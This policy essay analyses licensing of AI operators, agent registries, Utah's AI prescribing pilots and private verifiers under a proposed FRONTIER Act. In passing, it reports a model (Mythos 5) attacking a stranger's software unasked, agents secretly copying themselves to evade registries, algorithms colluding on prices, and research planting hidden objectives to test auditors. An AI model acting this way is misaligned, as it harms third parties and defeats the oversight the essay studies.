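Officials can use a vague fitness standard to exclude people they dislike. In the 1950s California's bar refused to admit Raphael Konigsberg as a lawyer, saying he had not proved his good moral character. He had declined to say whether he was a communist. The Supreme Court overturned the refusal in 1957, warning that such a vague standard could be "a dangerous instrument for arbitrary and discriminatory denial" of the right to practise. The bar then refused him again for obstructing its inquiry by not answering, and in 1961 the Court upheld that decision. Officials can therefore also use a demand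 for candour to exclude dissenters, if they may ask about anything.

Jayapal's plan to have Congress vote on the largest companies would make this danger worse. Legislators can vote against a company because its founder funds their opponents, or because a competitor in their district asked them to, and they don't have to give a reason. American banking had a similar problem. Until the 1830s state legislatures chartered banks one at a time, and politicians used the charters to reward allies. In 1838 New York replaced that system with a general law that let anyone who met its requirements open a bank.

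A legislature could protect applicants by listing the facts that justify refusal, such as a recent fraud conviction, a hidden owner or a false statement about an incident, and by requiring written reasons that a court can review. But a fixed list is easier to evade than a general standard, because a dishonest applicant knows exactly what to conceal. Officials who distrust a company for reasons outside the list could still license it with tighter limits on its agent, which could reduce the damage if their suspicions proved right.

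## Licensing the businesses that run agents and registering the agents

When officials approve a model or license the company that trained it, they don't examine the kitchenware wholesaler that uses it. The wholesaler chooses what its purchasing agent does, which tools and accounts it can use, who supervises it and which suppliers it deals with. A second wholesaler could run the same model without a supervisor and tell it to invent rival offers when it negotiates, without the officials knowing.

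These choices can matter as much as the model does. In AISI's replays of the July 2026 attack, an explicit instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most runs. Operators write such instructions and can forget to include them.

Few governments are ready to control such choices. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

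### Finding the business behind an agent

A supplier that gets an order by email may not know that an agent sent it, let alone whom to sue if the order is fraudulent. Hadfield compares this with company registration. A business that registers in an American state names someone at a fixed address to receive legal papers, so a creditor can sue it without tracking down the shareholders. She wants agents to have a public and lasting identity too, and a law that makes users or developers liable would have to link each agent to a person or business responsible for it.

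As with her registry of models, anyone who deals with an agent would have to check its registration, so an unregistered agent would struggle to buy or sell anything. But the check protects only people who knowingly trade with the agent, not, for example, a hospital whose computers it breaks into.

Someone who knows whom to sue may still lose the case. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. The wholesaler could argue that it never expected its agent to forge a delivery note. A legislature could make the registered operator pay anyway, or let agents hold their own assets, which a court could seize.

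*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes applying the law to the agents themselves through an "algorithmic corporation", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. Every contract or payment would need the corporation's digital certificate, so a court could trace it to the owners. The paper predicts that AIs in charge of a corporation's money would share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Corporations that shared control with AIs that had different goals would run out of money, and the survivors would each behave like a single agent that a fine can deter.

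The certificate looks workable with existing technology. The prediction about goals is much less certain, and even if it came true, an agent with a harmful goal might still manage its money well.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate registry. Each agent's entry would link it to a legal person, and a machine-readable mandate would state what the agent may do and when it must ask someone. Software attached to the agent would check significant actions against the mandate. Even an agent that existed for thirty seconds would leave a record of what it did and on whose authority. The design is ambitious, and the paper lists practical testing among the open questions.

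Private registries already exist. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, runs one that ties an agent to a domain and keeps a permanent log of registrations, renewals and revocations. Its basic check confirms who controls the domain, but confirming the organisation's identity takes an extended check. Hadfield notes that a private registry can govern only its members and the parties to a deal, so anyone else harmed by an agent would need a public one.

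Singapore is considering a public registry of agents. Its media and technology regulator is working with GoDaddy, Google and two other companies to find out whether the domain name system can identify agents. A minister told Parliament on 4 November 2026 that this work would help the government decide whether it needs a national registry, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* (2026) reports that the companies demonstrated identity checks between independent platforms in October.

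Singapore's government is building a registry of its own agents and the officers responsible for them. According to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026), the registry is part of a set of tools for about 150,000 public officers, and the tools can also stop an agent from deleting files or emailing outsiders. This is a sensible place to start because the government already knows these operators and can discipline them.

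### Licences for particular work

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need something like an occupational licence. Developers would have to give these agents specialised training, and the agents might be limited to approved platforms where others can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether a public or a private body should run the scheme.

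A lawyer who steals from clients can lose their licence and their career, but an agent may not care about losing its licence, so the penalty has to fall on the operator. An agent's mistakes are also more serious than a person's, because every copy of a licensed agent may misunderstand a rule in the same way. Examiners can give an agent far more test cases than they could give a human candidate, but they would learn little about its goals from the results.

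*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing each deployment, meaning a model together with its data, permitted actions, human supervision, shutdown controls and purpose. An authority would score it from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Every score would have to reach the threshold for that country and sector. If the threshold were 70, a deployment that scored 65 for control would fail even if its average score were 84. In safety-critical work, the low end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

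A successful applicant would get a digitally signed certificate stating its expiry date and any conditions. A hospital or insurer could check it automatically. The certificate would point to a fixed copy of the evidence, so nobody could later change the record of what the authority knew.

Saparning's formula defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass. Reversing the risk scale would easily fix this flaw. The alignment score is harder to fix because no standard test can establish an agent's goals, and a precise number might make officials more confident than the evidence justifies. The best part of the proposal is that the license application would include the wholesaler's choice of tools and supervisor.

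One version of an "AI driver's licence" would require users of advanced systems to take a course of five to twelve hours on safe and ethical use and then pass an exam. AI companies would have to check the licence before serving them. This version omits background checks to keep the licence cheap, so a fraudster could get one as easily as anyone else. An exam is also a weak test of whether someone can supervise an agent. A more useful test would be to give the wholesaler's staff a day of the agent's orders with a few planted errors and see how many they catch.

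| Scheme | What the wholesaler would do | Who would check | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator licence | Show that it can supervise the agent and pay for its mistakes | Licensing authority | The agent's goals and the firm's later instructions |
| Agent registration | Give the agent an identifier and accept responsibility for it | Public registry, then each supplier | The agent's reliability and goals, and the firm's competence and intentions |
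| Registry with mandates | Also write down what the agent may do | Registry and the software attached to the agent | The agent's goals, and whether the mandate is sensible |
| Occupational licence | Use a specially trained agent, if the law covers purchasing | Public or private licensing body | The agent's goals and the firm's intentions |
| Deployment certificate | Submit evidence on the agent, its access and its supervision | Certifying authority | The agent's goals, despite the score, and the firm's intentions |
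| AI driver's licence | Send its staff on a course | Examiner, then the AI company | The agent's reliability and goals, and the firm's intentions |

### China's filing system

China has gone further than most countries in requiring permission for AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. Officials examine the service and can hold it back, so the filing works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national process.

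The assessment mainly tests what a model writes. Hadfield mentions a 2024 draft standard under which a model must answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". Technical requirements published that year require at least 1,000 test questions, including political ones, and acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. A purchasing agent could pass and still cheat its suppliers. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese wholesaler could run its own purchasing agent without filing anything.

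Newer Chinese measures deal with agents directly. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies issued guidelines for systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). High-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the authorities also plan a national platform to give agents digital IDs. In June China followed with its first national standard for connecting agents, which includes "digital ID cards", according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026).

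The tiers would probably leave the wholesaler's agent to self-regulation, which seems about right for the harm it could do. But the guidelines also aim for 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. Officials who have to meet that target may not want to refuse many filings.

Separate rules issued in April require security assessments and algorithm filings for AI services that imitate human personalities, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. The rules took effect on 15 July, and two of the country's best-known AI services, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down their personalised agents the same day. Doubao gave "product adjustment" as the reason. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who suggested both compliance and poor commercial prospects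 as reasons. We therefore can't tell how much the rules contributed.

### Utah's permits for AI prescribing

Utah grants permissions that look more like operator licences. A 2024 state law lets officials agree not to enforce certain rules against a company while it tests an AI service. In January 2026 Utah announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor.

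The permission covers one company and one task. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the AI can renew prescriptions for 190 drugs, excluding pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI renews that class on its own. They continue to check samples afterwards, according to Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*.

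If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the 3/*n* rule would put the error rate below 1.2%. An AI that made a dangerous mistake in one of every 100 renewals would still have an 8% chance of a clean record. Doctronic had also told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in all but four of 500 cases (99.2%). But the company reviewed those cases itself, and they came from urgent care rather than renewals of long-standing prescriptions.

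Members of Utah's medical licensing board complained that the state had not consulted them beforehand, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). By July the board wanted the AI prescription pilot halted, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah had waived its own requirements and the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

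On 5 October Utah announced three more pilots, for renewing prescriptions, prescribing acne treatments and planning pelvic physiotherapy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that licensed professionals will at first review the AI's prescriptions and plans before patients receive them. In later phases of the prescription renewal pilot, they will review the renewals afterwards instead.

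The agreements run for 12 months, and outside evaluators will assess the products, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The companies need written approval before moving to a phase with less supervision. None of the three pilots had started when the French news report *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA* (2026) appeared shortly after the announcement.

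The AI builds a record on real patients while a professional can still stop a bad decision, as in the gradual release of a new drug. But the early phases reveal little about rare errors, or about patients who learn to manipulate the system once no doctor is watching. Excluding the drugs people are most likely to abuse reduces the danger from manipulation without relying on the AI's judgement.

### Developers that choose their customers

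Developers can also decide who gets to operate their models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Since 9 November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for its successor, Mythos 5.2. The general public gets Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that want fewer safeguards therefore need Anthropic's approval, which is in effect a private operator licence.

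A developer is well placed to do this because it knows its model better than any official does, and it can often watch how customers use the model and cut them off within minutes. But it earns money from the customers it approves, and it might turn down a competitor. Customers may have nowhere to appeal a wrongful refusal, and those refused for good reason can try a less careful developer.

A legislature could fix some of this by making the checks compulsory for the most dangerous abilities. Arbel and colleagues compare their basic form of agent identification with the rules that already require banks to establish who their customers are. The law could also require written reasons for a refusal. Even then, a check on the organisation wouldn't show what one of its employees means to do with the model.

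### Thousands of agents, copies and sales

A rule that applies to each agent separately is easy to evade. If the law required a licence only for an agent that spends more than $50,000 a month, an operator with 5,000 agents could have each spend $49,000, for a total of $245 million a month, without a licence. The limit has to apply to the combined spending of all an operator's agents, including those it runs through other companies.

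One person also can't properly supervise the 5,000 agents. If each agent refers one decision a day to a person, and each decision takes two minutes, the work takes 167 hours a day, enough to occupy 21 people full time. A single operator would end up approving most requests unread. Blycha and colleagues propose a cap on referrals for the whole group. When the agents exceed it, the software reduces what they may do, or stops them from creating more agents, until the responsible person catches up. An official could check from the logs whether the software enforces the cap, without judging any of the agents.

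Agents that create other agents are harder to trace. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that approved the plan.

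Under the registry that Blycha and colleagues describe, each copy an agent makes would need its own entry, filed under that agent's, before it could act. The operator would decide beforehand how many copies an agent may make. A copy could never have more authority than the agent that made it, and revoking an agent would also revoke every agent below it. An agent also couldn't approve its copies' requests for permission. If an agent with a $10,000 spending limit makes 17 copies that each inherit the limit, the group can spend $180,000 unless one limit covers them all.

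These entries would help the FBI trace the assistant's copies, but not the outside agents the copies consulted, unless those agents had entries too. An agent that copies itself secretly won't register the copy. Banks and suppliers could refuse to deal with an unregistered copy, but it could still attack computers, and a copy of an open-weight model could run on hardware that no official knows about.

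If the wholesaler sells its purchasing agent to a competitor, the buyer may also get the agent's memory of supplier prices, its passwords and its good track record. The registry can list the new owner, and the passwords should stop working on the day of the sale. The buyer should also need any operator licence the work requires, because the agent earned its track record under another firm's instructions and supervision.

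Without that rule, a firm with a bad history could buy an agent with a good one. Hadfield and Koh ask whether the law should allow such a market in reputations, and whether an agent should be permanently blacklisted for one broken contract. Blacklisting the agent would achieve little if its operator could set up another on the same model the next day, so it makes more sense to keep the violation on the operator's record, even after the agent is gone.

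### Privacy, cost and high-stakes actions

A registry of agents could become a record of people's private lives. If a patient's agent had to contact a government computer before every booking, officials could work out which clinics the patient visits. Businesses have similar worries about competitors. Blycha and colleagues would therefore put only identities, registrations and changes of ownership or status in the public registry, and leave the detailed records with the parties involved. The public could search the registry by agent but not by a person's name.

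A supplier could also check a signed certificate without contacting the registry. That protects privacy, but the supplier might not learn that officials had revoked the registration. If certificates expired every day, a revoked agent could keep operating for at most a day. That delay is tolerable if the agent is padding its orders, but too long if it is emptying bank accounts.

The workload is a stronger objection to licensing every operator than to registering them. If a million firms applied for a licence and each application took five hours to review, the reviews would take about 2,800 officials a year. If only 1% of those firms needed a licence, 28 officials could do it. The other firms would still have to register their agents, but they could do that automatically.

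The cheaper approach is to license only high-stakes actions, such as prescribing medicine, changing the settings of a power grid or moving more than a set sum of money. Pharmacies, grid companies and banks would have to turn away agents whose operators had no licence. The wholesaler would need a licence only if its agents' total spending went above the set sum. This approach fits the evidence on occupational licensing, which counts against licences for ordinary business agents.

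However, a list of high-stakes actions covers only the work that operators plan to give their agents. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project without being asked to, and an unlicensed purchasing agent with internet access might do something similar. Small actions can also add up to a large harm. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together, though no single price would look high-stakes. Operator licences can therefore be limited to high-stakes work only if someone else, such as the authority that approves models, has checked for dangerous skills that the operator does not plan to use.

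## Private verifiers licensed by the government

Few governments have the expertise to check a model for dangerous skills. Under two-level licensing, the government licenses private companies to examine the developers. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use such companies, known as independent verification organisations (verifiers).

Much of the argument for private verifiers concerns staff. Most people who can test a frontier model work for AI companies, and the normal federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, far below what those companies pay. A private verifier can match those salaries and pass the cost on to the developers. Representative Lori Trahan argued that the government "cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try" (quoted by thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*).

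Supporters also expect private verifiers to be faster. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Officials would therefore set only the goal, and verifiers would compete to develop better tests for it. But some knowledge exists only in government. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* mentions classified intelligence and expertise in defence against nuclear and biological weapons. Without that knowledge, a private verifier would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone build such a weapon.

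The main problem is that officials have to check the verifier too. It may be incompetent, or it may want to please the developer that pays it. If it reports that a model has no hidden goals, officials can't confirm this any more easily than if the developer had told them. There are only about five frontier developers and may be nearly as many verifiers, so officials might have no fewer companies to watch than before.

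### Who needs a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed version of two-level licensing is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents, usually within 72 hours |
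| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

Only the verifier needs a licence. It judges whether the developer's safety plan and precautions are good enough, while the yearly auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan. A developer that promised little and kept its promises could therefore pass the audit and still get a bad report from its verifier.

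A developer that had spent $9 billion on AI would not need a verifier, however dangerous its models were. The sponsors' June draft would have covered smaller developers, with verifiers examining frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeded $500 million, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

### How a verifier gets, uses and loses its licence

An applicant would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, describing the applicant's tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get developers to correct faults, and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. No applicant could meet this last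 requirement if it is read literally, because no known set of tests can guarantee how a frontier model will behave.

The verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and it would cover models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier would have seven days after that to judge whether the response is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order a halt.

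A less alarming report would not stop a release. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting its advice. ARI objects that this leaves developers to decide whether to release dangerous models. Even Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. They are right that a verifier would have too little influence if it found a danger that was serious but not imminent.

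The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This would give it a good reason to report flaws, but it might also protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, leaving officials to work out which ones matter.

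A careless verifier would have almost nothing to fear except losing its licence. The bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophes unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few companies might take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the protection is so broad that victims couldn't recover anything from a merely negligent verifier.

The developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. The bill forbids paying yearly auditors based on the result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent.

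Letting developers choose their verifier can make verification less reliable, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of three verifiers has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the government picks one at random, the model has a 20% chance of approval. If the developer can consult all three before hiring one that would approve the model, the chance rises to 49%. The Under Secretary's regulations would need to prevent developers from selecting verifiers this way.

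### The test of acceptable risk

A verifier would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by committing a cyber attack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

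Suppose a model produces benefits of $50 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes the test if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 5%. If the benefits double, the limit rises to 10%. The test therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who would be hurt get none of the benefits.

The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. A verifier that estimated it at 1% would approve the first model, and one that estimated it at 10% would not. Officials would have trouble showing that either verifier had done its work badly.

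The test also allows developers to neglect cheap precautions. If the yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion. A precaution costing $100 million that halved the chance would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but the developer could pass the test without it, because the benefits already exceed the expected harm. Also requiring developers to take any precaution worth more than it costs would close this gap.

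### Trahan's revision

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the revision, state laws that protect people better would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. This answers much of ARI's objection that the July bill would override state laws at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed, and the first report could take another six months.

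Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the revision also expands incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of building its successors, and submit to audits of it. These additions would let outsiders see work that may never involve a customer.

The revision keeps the private verifiers and still has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not signed on to the revision by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

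### How delegation failed at Boeing

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated some of its checks on aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all such work itself.

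By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS to act at lower speeds and move the tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about this change. Meanwhile, the FAA had increased the number of the aircraft's certification plans it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

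A House committee reported in September 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of a worrying simulator test and had not told the agency. In the test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. But in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay and layoff ranking.

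The FAA has also taken back some of the work it delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and began issuing them itself. It let Boeing resume part of that work only in September 2025.

Flying became much safer while the FAA was using delegation, so Boeing's failure doesn't show that delegation always fails. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be separate companies, so a developer couldn't cut an inspector's salary. But the developer could replace the verifier, and the government would depend on the developer to disclose late changes, as the FAA depended on Boeing. A verifier that examined an agent in March needs to know if the developer gives the agent new powers in May. The bill gives verifiers the access to find out, but officials would need enough expertise to notice when a verifier hadn't asked.

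### Auditors and the companies that pay them

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

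Under the old rules, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Under the new ones, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another team repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

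The experiment changed several rules together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Still, similar auditors reported much more honestly when the plants they audited no longer controlled their jobs and pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the repeated measurements in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require any such checks to be done regularly or at random, and the developer would still choose its usual verifier.

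Credit ratings show a similar effect. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's for the same bonds but rose to about the same level once S&P also charged issuers.

More competition doesn't necessarily help either. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. Fathom's competing verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient unless the government could reliably detect bad work.

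That is harder with AI than with pollution, because no instrument measures an agent's goals. An authority could instead test verifiers on models in which it has planted flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data.

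If the authority planted one flaw in each of five models, a verifier with a 50% chance of finding each flaw would have only about a 3% chance of finding all five. A few such tests could therefore expose a weak verifier, but only if it misses the kinds of flaw that the authority knows how to plant.

### Other ways to organise private oversight

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a broader scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete on cost and method, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

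Licensing private verifiers could work well where failures are common enough to count, such as billing errors by customer service agents, but catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are careful. Suppose a careless verifier oversees two developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is an 82% chance that neither causes one in ten years. If a careful verifier also oversees two developers, each with a 0.1% chance, the figure is 98%. The government would usually see the same clean record from both verifiers, and might learn which was careless only after a catastrophe.

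*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes voluntary certification that would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This avoids forcing an untested system on everyone. However, the developers with the most to gain are those whose models people are most likely to misuse. If a lax verifier certified them, victims could lose their right to compensation without getting any extra safety. The scheme would be safer if developers lost their protection whenever their verifier lost its licence, because they would have a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

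ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government examine developers itself at first and assign private verifiers to them later. Officials would learn what a good examination looks like before they had to judge a verifier's, and developers couldn't choose a lenient verifier. This plan fits the evidence from Boeing and Gujarat better than the FRONTIER Act does. But the government would first have to hire the experts whose scarcity was the main reason for using private verifiers.

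The Trump administration considered another approach in July, according to Lau and colleagues. It would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers couldn't choose a lenient regulator if there were only one, but together they might gain influence over it.

For now, the administration relies on a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply.

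The auditors' task is also narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". This is closer to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit than to its verification, because a control can operate as intended and still be weak.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. An auditor that starts work on time may therefore spend its first month checking controls before the companies have set minimum standards for them.

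## Licence conditions that limit harm without proof of good intentions

A licence can include conditions that work whatever the kitchenware wholesaler plans to do with its purchasing agent. This is useful because even an honest and expert verifier can't tell an official what those plans are. Some conditions cap the harm an agent can do, some reveal what the agent and its operator have done, and some make harm expensive for the company responsible.

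| Condition | Effect | Unknowns it makes less important | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access, spending, scale and users | Caps harm | All four | Harm that no limit covers |
| Waiting period | Caps the pace of development | The agent's reliability and goals, for a while | Faults that nobody finds in time |
| Logs and incident reports | Reveals conduct | Reliability and competence | Sudden harm and hidden incidents |
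| Resident evaluators | Reveals conduct | The developer's competence and intentions | Facts the company withholds |
| Whistleblower protection | Reveals conduct | Intentions | Firms where few people know the plan |
| Bond | Changes incentives | Intentions | Accidents, and firms with nothing to lose |
| Insurance | Changes incentives | Reliability and competence | Deliberate harm and very large losses |
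| Strict liability | Changes incentives | Reliability and goals | Harm greater than the company's assets |

### Caps on harm

A spending limit protects people better the sooner someone notices a problem. Suppose the wholesaler's agent may spend $2,000 a day. If an outside accountant checks its orders every week, the agent can waste at most $14,000 between checks. With monthly checks, the figure is about $60,000. An authority can set the daily limit by dividing the largest loss it would accept by the number of days between checks.

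Limiting a developer's number of users also limits the harm its agent can cause. If a flaw costs each customer $500, a developer with 1,000 customers causes $500,000 of damage before it fixes the flaw, and one with a million customers causes $500 million. The limit also reduces the benefits of a good agent in the same proportion, so it makes most sense in the first months.

Money is a poor measure of some harms. The attack by Mythos 5 during AISI's exercise, for example, cost almost nothing to carry out. For agents with hacking skills, limits on access matter more than limits on spending. A purchasing agent that can only read catalogues, send emails and pay from one account cannot install software on a stranger's computer.

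Officials can list the actions an agent may take and forbid all others, since they can't list every harmful action in advance. An agent can still misuse a permission it needs for its work, such as access to email.

### Records, reports and whistleblowers

If every reported error lowered the wholesaler's spending limit, the wholesaler would have a reason to hide errors. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes to NASA in confidence. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI authority could likewise leave the limit unchanged after a small error the firm reported promptly, and cut it sharply after one the firm concealed.

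A regulator can learn little about an operator's intentions from logs and reports, but the operator's employees may know them. If each employee who knows about a planned fraud has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65% when ten people know and 19% when only two know. Protecting employees from dismissal or rewarding them for reporting could raise these chances.

An operator that has replaced its purchasing staff with an agent has fewer employees who could report misconduct. Whistleblower protection is therefore likely to work better at a developer with thousands of employees than at the wholesaler.

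### Evaluators inside the company

Resident evaluators work inside a developer and can see things missing from its reports. In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) made them one of five principles for legislation, under which every frontier developer would have to admit evaluators with access like an employee's. The evaluators could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, and the proposal is modelled on bank supervision, according to a hostile commentary, HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

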